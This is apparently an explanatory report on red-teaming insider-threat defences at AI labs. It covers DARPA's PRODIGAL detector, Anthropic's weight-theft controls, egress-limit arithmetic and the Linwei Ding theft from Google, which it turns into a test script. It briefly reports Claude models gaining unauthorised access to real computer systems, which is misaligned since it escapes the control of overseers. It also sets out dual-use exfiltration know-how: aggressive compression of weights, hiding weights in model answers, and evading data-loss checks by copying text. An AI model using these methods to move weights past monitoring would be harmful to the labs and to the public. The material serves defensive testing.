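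Small signals also mattered when combined. When the researchers removed the 29 features that varied least across the company, RPAD's AUC for September fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that analysts who watch a short list of obvious warning signs would probably miss insiders of this kind.

### Sixteen months of results

The best detector changed from month to month, and researchers could identify it only after they saw the answer key. A security team would not have one, so PRODIGAL combined its detectors' results into a single ranking. The method started with the detector whose results for the most unusual 1 per cent of user-days best matched those of the others. It then added detectors that differed from the ones already chosen, if they did not weaken that match, and averaged the chosen detectors' scores.

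Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017) tested this combination in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, using 16 months of data between September 2012 and February 2014. The red team had planted 54 instances of 28 scenarios. The combined ranking's monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. Goldberg and colleagues describe this as within 5 per cent of the best single detector. That is true on average, but the gap was larger in three of the 16 months, reaching about 13 per cent.

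PRODIGAL ranked user-days instead of raising alarms, so its results can't be neatly sorted into scenarios found and missed. Some thefts stood out clearly. One employee who took files before leaving the company scored 1.00 (after rounding), while another who did much the same scored 0.85. Three variants of a theft by screenshot scored 0.81, 0.93 and 0.99. The scenario in which an employee misused her manager's computer was among the hardest to detect, with scores between 0.72 and 0.81. This may be because the records showed her activity under someone else's name. Compromised and shared credentials cause the same problem.

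The detectors written for a particular crime did worse than expected. The combined ranking usually beat the detector that best fitted the planted scenario. On two of the three screenshot thefts, the detector for intellectual property theft had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. When Young and colleagues switched off the crime-specific detectors, the combined ranking's AUC hardly changed.

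The experiment could not measure the true rate of false alarms. The researchers treated every genuine record as innocent, although they had no way to check. If a real thief worked at the company, ranking that person highly would have lowered PRODIGAL's score. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the planted insiders were too rare and too varied to support strong claims that the results would repeat.

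The experiment also did not measure time to detect. PRODIGAL processed the research data in monthly batches, and at its slowest needed 10 days to load the company's records, two to calculate the features and seven to run the detectors. A thief could have left long before the ranking was ready. The team built another version that scored real activity every week for security staff to review, but when the project ended, Reardon and colleagues still listed evaluation by working analysts as future work.

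### The synthetic CERT dataset

Few researchers can obtain a real company's records, which are private and expensive to collect and label. CERT therefore also produced synthetic data, in which software generates the whole company, including the employees, their routine work and the insiders' acts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how such data supported a research programme and discuss the data's limits, including what "realistic" should mean for an invented company. At least one other ADAMS team worked with both kinds of data. The University of Maryland's *Final Report for the DARPA ADAMS Project* (2014) lists a CERT dataset alongside the programme's real records.

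Synthetic data has two advantages over the ADAMS records. Its makers know which employees are innocent, so researchers can calculate a false alarm rate. Researchers can also share the data and compare methods on the same test without exposing anyone's private messages.

However, that false alarm rate applies only to the invented company. Real employees change projects, cover for sick colleagues, work through the night before a deadline and install odd software. If the simulated employees are more regular than this, any departure from routine stands out and the detector looks better than it is. A detector may also learn small differences between the program that wrote the normal activity and the one that wrote the attacks. The merged ADAMS records could have had this flaw too, but only the planted part was artificial.

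Synthetic datasets also tend to leave out network traffic and low-level system records, which a security team at an AI lab would rely on to notice a large transfer. Public datasets identify the insiders, so anyone who downloads one can adjust a detector until it does well on those insiders, whereas the ADAMS red team kept their identities secret until the detectors had run. If the same insider's activity appears in both the training and test portions of a public dataset, the detector may only have to recognise someone it has already seen.

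Some researchers now give a language model an employee's logs and ask whether they suggest a threat. Others have groups of models simulate the staff of an invented company, including insiders, to produce more varied data. Both uses may inflate detection scores. Papers have described the CERT scenarios since 2013, so the scenarios may be in a model's training data, and the model may partly be reproducing memorised answers. When similar models simulate the employees and judge them, the simulated behaviour may be easier for the judging model to predict than that of real people. A lab considering such a detector in 2026 should therefore ask for a blind test on real records, as in ADAMS.

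### Why most alerts are false

False alarms also outnumber true alerts across a whole workforce, because so few staff are insiders. Suppose a lab has 10,000 staff, three of whom are stealing from it, and its detector catches 90 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, the detector would flag 2.7 insiders (0.9 × 3) and about 100 other staff (0.01 × 9,997), so fewer than 3 per cent of the people flagged would be insiders.

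Even if the detector caught all three insiders, the share of true alerts would rise only from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.027 per cent, or one innocent person in 3,700.

The planted insiders in ADAMS made up about 0.2 per cent of users in a month, compared with 0.03 per cent in the example. If a detector had the same error rates at such a lab, insiders would therefore make up a smaller share of the list it produced. Reardon and colleagues call the false positive rate "exceptionally high" because hostile user-days are so rare.

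PRODIGAL's developers therefore saw its rankings as leads for further checks. Suppose an analyst in the example compares each flagged person's activity with their assigned tasks. If this check keeps 90 per cent of the real insiders and clears 95 per cent of the innocent staff, about seven people remain, and roughly a third of them are insiders. The improvement will be smaller if the analyst repeats the detector's mistakes, for example by taking the same unusual but legitimate project for theft.

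The lab also has to decide what happens to the other 100 people. An alert that leads someone to read a project plan does little harm, but one that leads to a suspended account or an interview does a lot. With these numbers, serious action based on an alert alone would almost always be taken against an innocent person.

### How many simulations a claim needs

Tests with planted records are easy to repeat, which helps in running enough of them to support a claim. A detector that catches all of 20 planted thefts could still miss up to about 14 per cent of such thefts, at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − 0.14)²⁰ is about 0.05.

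To show that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, the lab would need the detector to catch 59 thefts in a row. If the detector missed one, the lab would need 93 thefts in total. The lab also has to decide in advance what counts as catching a theft, such as ranking it among the 50 user-days that analysts can check each day. Otherwise it could choose a more generous cut-off after seeing the results.

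These calculations assume that the tests are independent and of the same kind. The six planted insiders of October 2012 belonged to two groups following the same plot, so they provide less evidence than six separate thefts would. Each scenario appeared about twice on average over the 16 months, and a detector that caught both instances could still have a true miss rate as high as 78 per cent for that scenario. The ADAMS results are therefore better evidence that this kind of detection can work across many plots than of how reliably it would catch any one of them.

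### Whether planted scenarios only test their authors' imagination

A red team can plant only the scenarios it has thought of. *Combining Generated Data Models with Formal Invalidation for Insider Threat Analysis* (2014) points out that generated insider data always rests on scenarios written by experts, and proposes formal methods for exploring those scenarios more systematically. If test writers and detector designers imagine the same kinds of theft, good scores may reflect only their shared assumptions.

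One reply is to have independent authors write the scenarios, as ADAMS did. This helped because the red team produced cases that PRODIGAL's developers had not considered. Reardon and colleagues name three: an espionage volunteer, an insider who worked through another person's machine, and attempts to get around the monitoring software. Each of the two lowest-scoring months included one of the first two. But the pattern is not consistent, because the espionage scenario scored 0.84 in another month and an attempt to get around the monitoring scored 0.98.

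The red team was not fully independent of the developers. Carnegie Mellon researchers worked on PRODIGAL's detectors, while CERT, part of the same university, led the red team. Both sides also drew on CERT's published guide to insider cases, the red team for its scenarios and the developers for their crime-specific detectors. There is no sign that anyone leaked answers, but a lab that wants a harder test should choose scenario writers who do not rely on the same guide as its security team.

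Scenario writers can also base their scripts on real cases, which contain details that few people would invent. One ADAMS scenario imitated Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who leaked military and diplomatic files in 2010, and a lab could base a similar script on the theft of AI files from Google. But case files describe only people who were caught, so a test built only from known cases may favour methods that already get people caught.

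Unannounced variants address a narrower problem, which is that a detector may recognise one version of a plot but miss the next. If the red team had planted only the version of the screenshot theft that scored 0.99, the method would have looked much more reliable than it did across all three versions. Variants still follow the original author's idea, so they cannot replace new authors or new cases.

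### Using the method at an AI lab

An AI lab could adapt the ADAMS design to its own records, though the version described here is derived from the experiment and not from any lab's published practice. The lab would copy a month of logs from its training cluster, file stores and identity system into a closed environment and replace names with codes. An outside author would then plant a few hostile sequences, such as a researcher gradually collecting checkpoints from other teams' projects, along with some innocent sequences that look suspicious. The control group would hold the answer key. The lab's analysts would receive the normal number of alerts and investigate them as usual, which would test the human investigation that ADAMS left out.

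PRODIGAL could compare each person with thousands of others. That would be harder at a lab, where perhaps only a few dozen people can read the final weights, and they may have little in common. Replacing names with codes would also give such a small group little privacy, because colleagues could recognise one another from their projects and working hours. The lab would need to restrict who sees the data and state in writing that the planted acts are not evidence about the employees whose records contain them.

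Testing with planted records also relies on the assumption that the lab's monitoring would have captured the act. If a storage system doesn't log who reads its files, a red team can still write a convincing record of someone reading them, and the test will credit the detector for finding a record the real system would never have produced. The lab should therefore carry out some of the planted acts on the live system, using harmless stand-ins, and check that matching records appear.

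## Stealing model weights: egress limits and how to test them

Theft of model weights is well suited to a live test because a harmless file of the same size can stand in for the weights. The detectors in the DARPA experiment had to pick out a thief from a month of ordinary office activity, whereas a thief who takes weights has to move a very large file out of a network that such files rarely leave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its defences against this kind of theft, and a lab can base a test on them.

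The main account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out which protections its models need as they become more capable. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but could not rule it out. The standard covers both safeguards on the model's answers and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic counted more than 100 new security controls and explained a handful of them.

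### Between a researcher and the weights

A researcher who needs to work with the weights would meet the main controls in roughly this order:

1. The researcher starts without standing access. In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company intended to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights and to give researchers tools that do not open the weights directly.
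2. To get access, the researcher uses a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second employee to approve the request.
3. The permission lasts for a limited period and then lapses automatically.
4. The researcher's laptop runs only software that the company has approved in advance, a control known as allowlisting.
5. If the researcher wants to change code in the repositories that hold weights or security systems, the change needs a cryptographic signature and, in some cases, extra reviews.
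6. An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave the secure environment where the weights are.

Temporary access restricts the researcher and also makes monitoring easier. If only a few people can open the weights on a given day, defenders have fewer access events to check, and each one should match an approved request.

Two-party approval stops a single dishonest employee, or a single stolen account, from getting access to the weights. It does not stop two people working together, and it depends on how carefully the second person reads the request. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a similar problem with the company's AI coding tool, which usually asks an employee before running a command they have not already allowed. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because nearly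 all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people become less careful. Someone who approves access to weights every week could easily become less careful in the same way.

Allowlisting mainly defends against malicious programs from outside, and Anthropic claims only that it blocks less sophisticated ones. It does much less against insiders, who can misuse the approved programs they already use to copy and move files.

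Anthropic listed ten notable controls for weights in the February report. Besides egress limits, two-party approval, allowlisting and security keys, they are:

- approval of individual devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud anyone can store weights
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between networks of different sensitivity
- central monitoring
- a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

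Several of these defences mainly protect against outsiders. An employee using their own key and an approved laptop at an approved location passes the key, device and location checks and can log in again every hour. Against that person, the lab relies mostly on two-party approval, egress limits, storage restrictions and monitoring, so an insider test should concentrate on those four.

An appendix to Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, lists ten controls of the same kinds, according to the independent commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company withheld its caveats on six of them and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the four controls that matter most against insiders have known gaps. In 2025 the company said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A lab's own testers can ask for the list of exceptions,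 which is a good place to start.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Transfer time is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 1 megabyte a second, a hypothetical 1-terabyte model takes about 11.6 days to transfer. If the thief first makes the file 16 times smaller, the transfer takes about 17 hours.

| Egress limit | 1 terabyte | The same model, compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
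| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 7.2 days |

A lab can also work backwards from its own response time. Suppose its defenders need 24 hours to notice a transfer and stop it. The limit then has to be below about 11.6 megabytes a second to protect the uncompressed file, or below about 0.7 megabytes a second to protect the compressed one. The lab therefore needs measured detection times from earlier tests to choose a limit.

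The limit has to apply to the total amount of data leaving the environment. If 20 machines may each send 1 megabyte a second, together they can send a terabyte in about 14 hours.

In 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and experimental. It expected to reach rates low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had broken into much of its network. The 2025 report does not give the rate. Anthropic wrote that, as a side benefit, setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

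A lab can set a very low limit where it stores finished weights, because little else needs to leave. A low limit is harder to set on the servers that answer customers, which have to send data out all day. A service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text sends out about 3 terabytes a day. A limit just high enough for that traffic would let a thief send out a 1-terabyte model in eight hours if nobody checked what the traffic contained.

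### How far weights can shrink

The figure of 16 times comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but those compressed models have to work well and quickly straight away. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief can compress a model much more, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and spend time and computing power repairing it later.

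Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list of patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. To repair the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the patterns and trained them further. They tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family, which normally store each parameter (one learned number) in 16 bits. They measured how much quality was lost with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25.

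| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with minimal loss, but their test scores support a weaker claim. The "16 times" result comes from compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14 times. The larger model lost 22 points when compressed 11 times, and at 5 times it did no better than with an existing compression method. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger model, because the researchers used 50 million tokens of training data to repair it and a billion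 to repair the smaller one. Even a billion tokens was about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. The repair could not have created the ability by itself, because a model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training.

The figure of 100 times or more comes instead from Brown and colleagues' measurements of how closely compressed weights matched the originals. Larger models seemed to survive compression better. For Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the match stayed close even at 160 times. They lacked the computing resources to test what the compressed model could still do. It is unknown whether a frontier model would remain useful after this much compression.

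Some stored models already use fewer than 16 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their full size. A file at 4 bits per parameter needs only fourfold compression to match the size of a 16-bit file compressed sixteenfold. A lab should therefore base its calculations on the smallest version of the model it keeps anywhere. Planning for a sixteenfold reduction from 16 bits is a reasonable precaution, though the experiments do not show that it is achievable for large models.

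Compressing the weights could expose a thief. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out the computing this requires on the victim's servers, which defenders might notice. It would be weaker evidence against an insider at a lab where researchers routinely compress models, so defenders would have to check whether a job that reads a full set of weights and writes a smaller one is part of anyone's assigned work.

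### Weights hidden in a model's answers

The attacker in this study is not a physical insider. Brown and colleagues assumed an outsider who has already broken into a server that runs the model for customers and who cannot plug in a USB drive. The defender inspects everything that leaves the server, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days required is:

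days = size after compression ÷ (data sent per account per day × number of accounts × share of that data that can carry hidden content)

Brown and colleagues made a rough estimate of how long it would take to steal the weights of a model the size of GPT-4, which they took to have 1.8 trillion parameters. They assumed the attacker could control up to 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users and hide data in up to a tenth of the output. At these upper limits, if users receive only text, stealing the weights takes 6,000 days uncompressed and about 188 days if they are compressed 32 times. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes about 118 days uncompressed and less than four days compressed.

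They also assumed that the defender has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the attack each day. The attacker's chance of finishing is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of days the attack takes. For text alone, that gives about 0.2 per cent without compression and 83 per cent with it. These results depend on the assumptions. The 32-fold compression slightly exceeds anything in the MMLU tests, and the detection rate is a guess that stays the same however much data the attacker sends.

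Checking whether the answers are genuine, known as inference verification, would partly block this route. A trusted computer can regenerate a sample of the answers, using the same prompts and random choices, and compare them with what the server sent. The match will not be perfect, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, and those differences leave some room for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) studied this check as a way to make hiding data harder on servers with upload limits. In the formula above, reducing the share of output that can carry hidden content from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lengthen the compressed text-only theft from 188 days to more than five years. The check would not stop an employee from copying the file directly from storage.

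Brown and colleagues also tried three changes to the weights themselves. Extra training to make a model harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder.

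The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read the full code after further training of the model. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The watermark is the most useful of the three against insiders, although it does not prevent theft. If each approved copy has its own code, investigators can trace a leaked copy to one approval and the people involved in it.

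### A test with decoy weights

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find weak controls, but it gave no results. The test below is based on its published controls and the compression study. The last column shows which parts the company has documented and which are new.

| Step | What counts as a pass | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Store decoy weights as if they were a new model | Storage rules, access lists and logs treat the decoy like real weights. An account without permission cannot open it. | Documented: plans for fake weights as bait (2024) and use of decoys in general (2025). Derived: using a decoy in a simulated theft. |
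| Send approval requests that deserve refusal | The approver refuses all of them and reports the suspicious ones. Nobody can approve their own request. Permissions lapse on time. | Documented: two-party approval and expiring access. Derived: the false requests. |
| Transfer a decoy quickly | The egress limit holds, and a defender stops the transfer before a compressed copy could have left. | Documented: the limit. Derived: the transfer and the deadline. |
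| Transfer a decoy slowly | A defender notices the growing total and stops the transfer before it finishes. | Derived. |
| Copy a decoy to removable media | The copy fails and a defender receives an alert. | Derived. |
| Repeat the transfers at an outside provider's site | The results match those at the lab, and alerts from the site reach the lab's analysts. | Documented: partners must have equivalent controls. Derived: the transfers. |

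This is an assumed-breach test, so the red team starts with a researcher's account. The test needs two decoy files, one of 1 terabyte to stand in for the full model and one of 62.5 gigabytes to stand in for the same model after sixteenfold compression. Both contain random numbers and a canary. The testers need a separate small file because random numbers hardly compress. Every transfer goes to a machine the lab owns outside the protected network.

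Anthropic's 2024 plans included using fake weights as bait, since any attempt to open them would reveal an intruder. Such bait works less well against insiders, who may know which models exist and ignore one they haven't heard of. This doesn't matter in the transfer test, because the red team knows the file is fake and is testing whether anyone notices it leaving.

To test the approval step, the testers write requests that a careful colleague would turn down. One might cite a project that has ended, and another might ask for far more access than the stated task requires. They mix these with genuine requests, since an approver who refused everything would otherwise pass. The control group has to make sure that a mistaken approval opens only the decoy. The write-up should describe how the approval process performed without naming the approver, who was doing a routine job and did not volunteer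 for a test. Ten correct refusals are too few to show that the process is reliable.

The fast transfer tests the limit and the alarm separately. The red team tries to send the large decoy as fast as the network allows. If the limit is 10 megabytes a second, the defenders have 1.7 hours before as much data as the compressed model contains has left. If the limit holds but nobody responds, the lab should still record a finding. The red team should also try to write the decoy to a cloud storage account outside the lab's control. Anthropic's storage restrictions should reject that attempt.

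The slow transfer sends the small decoy at a rate low enough that no single hour looks unusual. At 0.1 megabytes a second, this takes about a week. The large decoy would take almost four months, longer than most tests can run. The slow test is needed because a system that watches only for sudden peaks will pass the fast one.

Removable media bypass the egress limit. A portable drive can hold a terabyte, and compressing the weights reduces the capacity needed. Anthropic's list of ten controls does not mention removable media, though its restrictions on devices and storage may partly cover them. The best result is that the testers cannot get the decoy onto any machine with a port they can reach. A blocked port on a laptop is a weaker pass because it depends on a single setting.

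The last step needs the provider's written consent. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including insider threat protection, audit logs and their own security testing, but only a test shows whether those controls are in place on a given day. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. No insider was involved, but trying to send a small marked file out of that environment might have revealed the open connection before any model used it.

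Labs can automate simple checks of this kind. Anthropic already runs some when engineers change its infrastructure, for example to confirm that two machines meant to be isolated from each other cannot exchange traffic. A lab could also try to send a harmless marked file through every network exit each day, although this would test only the connections, not the people who approve access or read alerts.

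### Insiders outside the standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover every insider. Earlier versions of the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described this as a minor revision. It activated the standard the same month.

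The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the policy defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. Any other insider is basic. The two-party approval system exists for people who can request access, so everyone who uses it to reach those systems is a sophisticated insider and falls into the excluded group.

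Critics argue that this leaves out the people most able to take the weights. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* focuses on a different part of the policy, the promise to protect against corporate espionage teams, which it takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three companies offer Claude through their cloud services. If some of their staff can reach the machines that process the weights, the same person might count both as a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, and as an insider with access, whom it excludes. The policy's wording does not settle which rule applies.

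Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, including those that recruit insiders, from its standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That reasoning does not cover an employee who acts alone and sells or publishes the weights, because the less capable groups that the standard is meant to stop could then obtain them. In February 2026, Anthropic said it excluded sophisticated insiders because defending against them requires more investment in security than it had yet made. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats that the company has not reached this level of security and adds that no other frontier developer has either. Outsiders cannot check the claim about competitors, because labs publish too little about their security.

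Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, according to the same commentary. New computing sites come from providers whose security varies, and attackers gain from more capable models faster than defences improve. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to copy a model by training another on its answers.

The critics are right about who the exclusion leaves out, but two-party approval, expiring access and egress limits still apply to these people. Anthropic does not claim that these measures are enough, and when it activated the standard, it promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats". A lab should test its defences even against people whom its policy excludes. The red team can run the decoy test once with an account that cannot request access to weights and once with an account that can. It can then report the results separately,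 because a pass in the first run is almost no evidence of a pass in the second.

The policy has since moved towards the critics' position, at least in its recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 version advises the whole industry to protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. Usually a senior executive authorises the exercise and the control group reports to management. To test this protection, the board or an outside body would have to authorise the exercise instead, and the red team would need to find out whether an instruction from the chief executive can get a request approved without the usual checks.

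## Copying training data and confidential files: the Google theft as a test script

Most of what an AI lab keeps secret is far smaller than its model weights, so an egress limit does little to protect it. In the best-documented theft of such material, Google software engineer Linwei Ding spent almost a year copying documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Prosecutors have published dates for nearly every step, which makes the case unusually easy to turn into a test.

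### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs the chips in its AI data centres, and his job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into the notes app on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the machines built around them, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights or training data.

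Press reports give different totals because they count different things. The figure of 500 files comes from the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), and prosecutors doubled it a year later. At trial they put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They alleged that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* gives a lower page count, "more than two thousand", because it counts only the pages containing trade secrets. Some accounts date the theft to 2023, but both indictments put the first upload in May 2022.

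A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*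 (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

According to The Wire China's report from the trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the documents to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. That mattered to his defence but makes no difference to a test, because Google had lost control of the files once they were in his account.

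### Which controls reacted

Google used a data loss prevention system, which looks for confidential material leaving the network, to monitor and log certain transfers. The company also logged uploads to outside storage services. It collected badge scans, login addresses and two-factor checks in one database, which software and analysts reviewed regularly. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the database was supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

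None of this stopped the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* that, according to a Google security manager's testimony, Ding's copying removed the information identifying Google as the author. This suggests that the system relied heavily on such markings and much less on the text itself. The transfers still left records, which Google found when it eventually searched Ding's activity history.

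The first upload anyone acted on was on 2 December 2023, when Ding was in China and used a second personal account. It contained 66 files, according to The Wire China. Some had information about Google employees, and the company worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. He had uploaded 129 files on one day in May 2022 without any reaction, so the content of the files seems to have mattered more than their number, although Google may also have changed its alert rules in between.

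In a video interview on 8 December, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's confidential information, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. Google found the records of his earlier uploads three weeks later, so a search of his history before the case closed would probably have exposed the main theft.

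In the same week, on 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in California while he was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be working from the office. According to Bloomberg Government, the helper was one of his former interns. This made the badge a shared credential, and each scan looked valid. On 8 December the entry system recorded Ding as in the office, although he spoke to the investigator that day from a dark room in China, where it was 1 a.m. The indictment describes the location signal but does not indicate that it fired. Investigators discovered the scans on about 29 December, when they watched the camera footage.

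A tip led to that discovery. Ding had resigned on 26 December, and three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan. Google suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his history. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last in that series.

Google could reconstruct the theft because it kept its logs for a long time. The federal agency that CISA tested kept its logs for 60 to 90 days. If Google had kept its logs for only 90 days, its search would have gone back only to the end of September 2023 and found none of the uploads from the main theft.

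### The timeline as a test script

The script below is an assumed-breach test based on the Ding case, with canaries added. It uses an ordinary engineer's access and a fictional personnel record. It does not describe a documented exercise at Google or any other lab.

| Stage | Control that should react | Harmless canary | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual reading | Alerts on access outside a person's assigned work | A design document for an invented project | An analyst asks why the test account opened it |
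| Conversion to another format | Inspection of file contents | An invented phrase in the document's text and in a diagram | The system recognises the phrase in the new file |
| Transfer to a personal account | Data loss prevention | The converted document, sent to an outside account that the lab controls | The transfer fails and a defender follows up the attempt |
| Outside employment | The channel for reporting concerns | A tip about the fictional employee's start-up | Someone searches the test account's transfer history |
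| Absence covered by a colleague | Comparison of badge scans with login locations | A test badge scanned at one site while the test account logs in from another | An analyst checks the camera footage the same day |
| Departure | Exit review and withdrawal of access | Canary transfers made months earlier | The reviewer finds them before the account closes |

A canary document works only if few people have a reason to open it. Google said it restricted its trade secrets to employees whose work required them, but Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. The jury's verdict does not establish how many people had access to each file. If the defence's figure is right, an alert on unusual readers would have been unlikely to single out Ding. A lab should leave the canary in place for a month before the test and count how often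 curious colleagues and automated search tools open it.

For the conversion stage, the mark has to be part of the content, because copying can remove labels and author information. The defence also argued that Google's confidentiality labelling system was incoherent, Bloomberg Government reported, so testers should use one labelled canary and one unlabelled canary. They also need an image canary, because Ding's files included 4,374 screenshots and a text-only search would not find a phrase inside a picture.

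The transfer stage is hard to defend because staff may use the same cloud service at work and at home. Ding sent his files to a personal account on Google's own service. Blocking the service would stop legitimate work, so the control has to distinguish company accounts from personal ones. The test should include a transfer to each.

Outside employment is difficult for any technical system to detect. Google's contract banned competing work, but Ding never disclosed his role at Zhisuan or his earlier post as chief technology officer of another Chinese company, Rongshu. Google's logs did contain some evidence, because in August 2023 he uploaded a product video from his work computer to his personal account and made it public. An executive at the start-up programme he had applied to watched it three days later. The programme also published a profile of him the day after his investor presentation,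 about five weeks before Google found out. A lab could search the internet for its employees' names, but this would be intrusive and would mostly turn up innocent side projects. Testing the response to a tip is easier to justify. The control group sends a tip about the fictional employee and records how long it takes someone to look at the account's transfers.

The badge test needs a consenting colleague and a second site that belongs to the lab. The badge, like the account, should be made for the test. The physical security team often holds badge data while another team monitors logins, and the test shows whether anyone compares the two. It is also relevant to Google's rule limiting network access for staff who travel to certain countries, because that rule depends on the company knowing where its employees are.

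For the departure stage, the control group has to make a few canary transfers several months before it enters a resignation for the fictional employee. A review that covers only the last 30 days will miss the transfers. Ding kept his network access for three days after he resigned, until Google withdrew it because of the tip.

The test could also include an interview like the one with Ding. After an analyst flags the test account, a tester plays the employee, gives a plausible explanation and signs a statement that they no longer have the files. The investigator passes if they search the account's full history before closing the case.

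Catching the test account at the first stage is a good result but leaves the other controls untested, so the control group can record the time and continue with a new account. It should also check whether separate warnings reach the same person. During one week in December 2023, Google had a flagged upload, badge scans in California and an employee who did not appear to be in the office. Each could have had an innocent explanation, but together they called for a closer look.

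### Why training data is harder to guard than weights

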